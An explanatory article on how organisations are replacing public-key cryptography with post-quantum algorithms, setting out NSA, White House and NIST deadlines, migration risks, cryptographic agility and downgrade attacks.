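Replacement begins with an inventory, because most organisations don't know where they use public-key cryptography. Websites and remote logins use it, but so do door locks, payment terminals, backup systems and the code that checks software updates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the NSA's other instructions to operators, which are to modernise the systems that issue certificates, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move web connections to TLS 1.3, the current version, with approved settings. For systems that can't yet switch, the guidance allows larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

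The US government had set its main deadlines before the December warnings. An executive order of 22 June 2026 made agencies appoint someone to lead the migration to post-quantum cryptography and set dates for their most important systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Two days later, the White House budget director issued instructions for carrying out the order (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) gives the exact dates.

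NIST then published its timetable in October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). After 2030, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Deprecation means that both remain permitted, but their users accept some risk. NIST will disallow both after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* summarises the separate rules for national security systems.

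| Who | What has to happen | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US Commerce Department | Finish a trial migration | 31 December 2027 |
| Google | Move its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Set up shared keys with post-quantum methods | 31 December 2030 |
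| US agencies, for their most important systems | Use post-quantum signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Users of NIST standards | Treat RSA and elliptic curves as deprecated | After 2030 |
| Users of NIST standards | Stop using them | After 2035 |
| All US national security systems | Complete the change | 2035 |

Some of these dates will probably move. On 3 December, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what the weaknesses are, have cut their own schedules from several years to less than seven months. That suggests they take the risk seriously, but they run modern software that they control, so their schedules are a poor guide to what a hospital or power company can manage.

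Moving too fast is also risky. Soghoian fears a rush like the one to fix computers before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that badly prepared changes could take important systems offline. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Kobie cites a report that only 27% of companies are on course to have the necessary protection in good time.

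The US deadlines put key exchange before signatures because traffic recorded now could be decrypted later. Long-lived equipment is an exception. If the chip that checks a machine's updates has an old signature algorithm built in, anyone who later breaks that algorithm can install malicious software on the machine, and the owner may have to replace the hardware. Buyers of such equipment therefore need post-quantum signatures from the start.

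Organisations also need to make the next replacement easier, in case the new algorithms fail too. Security specialists call this cryptographic agility, which Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, defines as the ability to swap algorithms quickly. SemiWiki describes a basic technique for this, which is to keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file or management console so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a programmer to revise the code.

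Changing the algorithm in a settings file is not enough if the rest of the system assumes a particular one. A common type of elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. A program or message format that reserves exactly 64 bytes can't use ML-DSA. Engineers therefore have to test actually switching algorithms, including on their slowest devices.

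Operators also have to turn off the old algorithm. If a server supports both the old and new algorithms, an attacker may be able to interfere with the start of a connection so that the two sides agree on the weaker one. TLS 1.3 guards against this by having the server sign a record of the negotiation. But an attacker who can forge that signature can forge the record too, so users are fully protected only once their devices refuse the broken algorithm.
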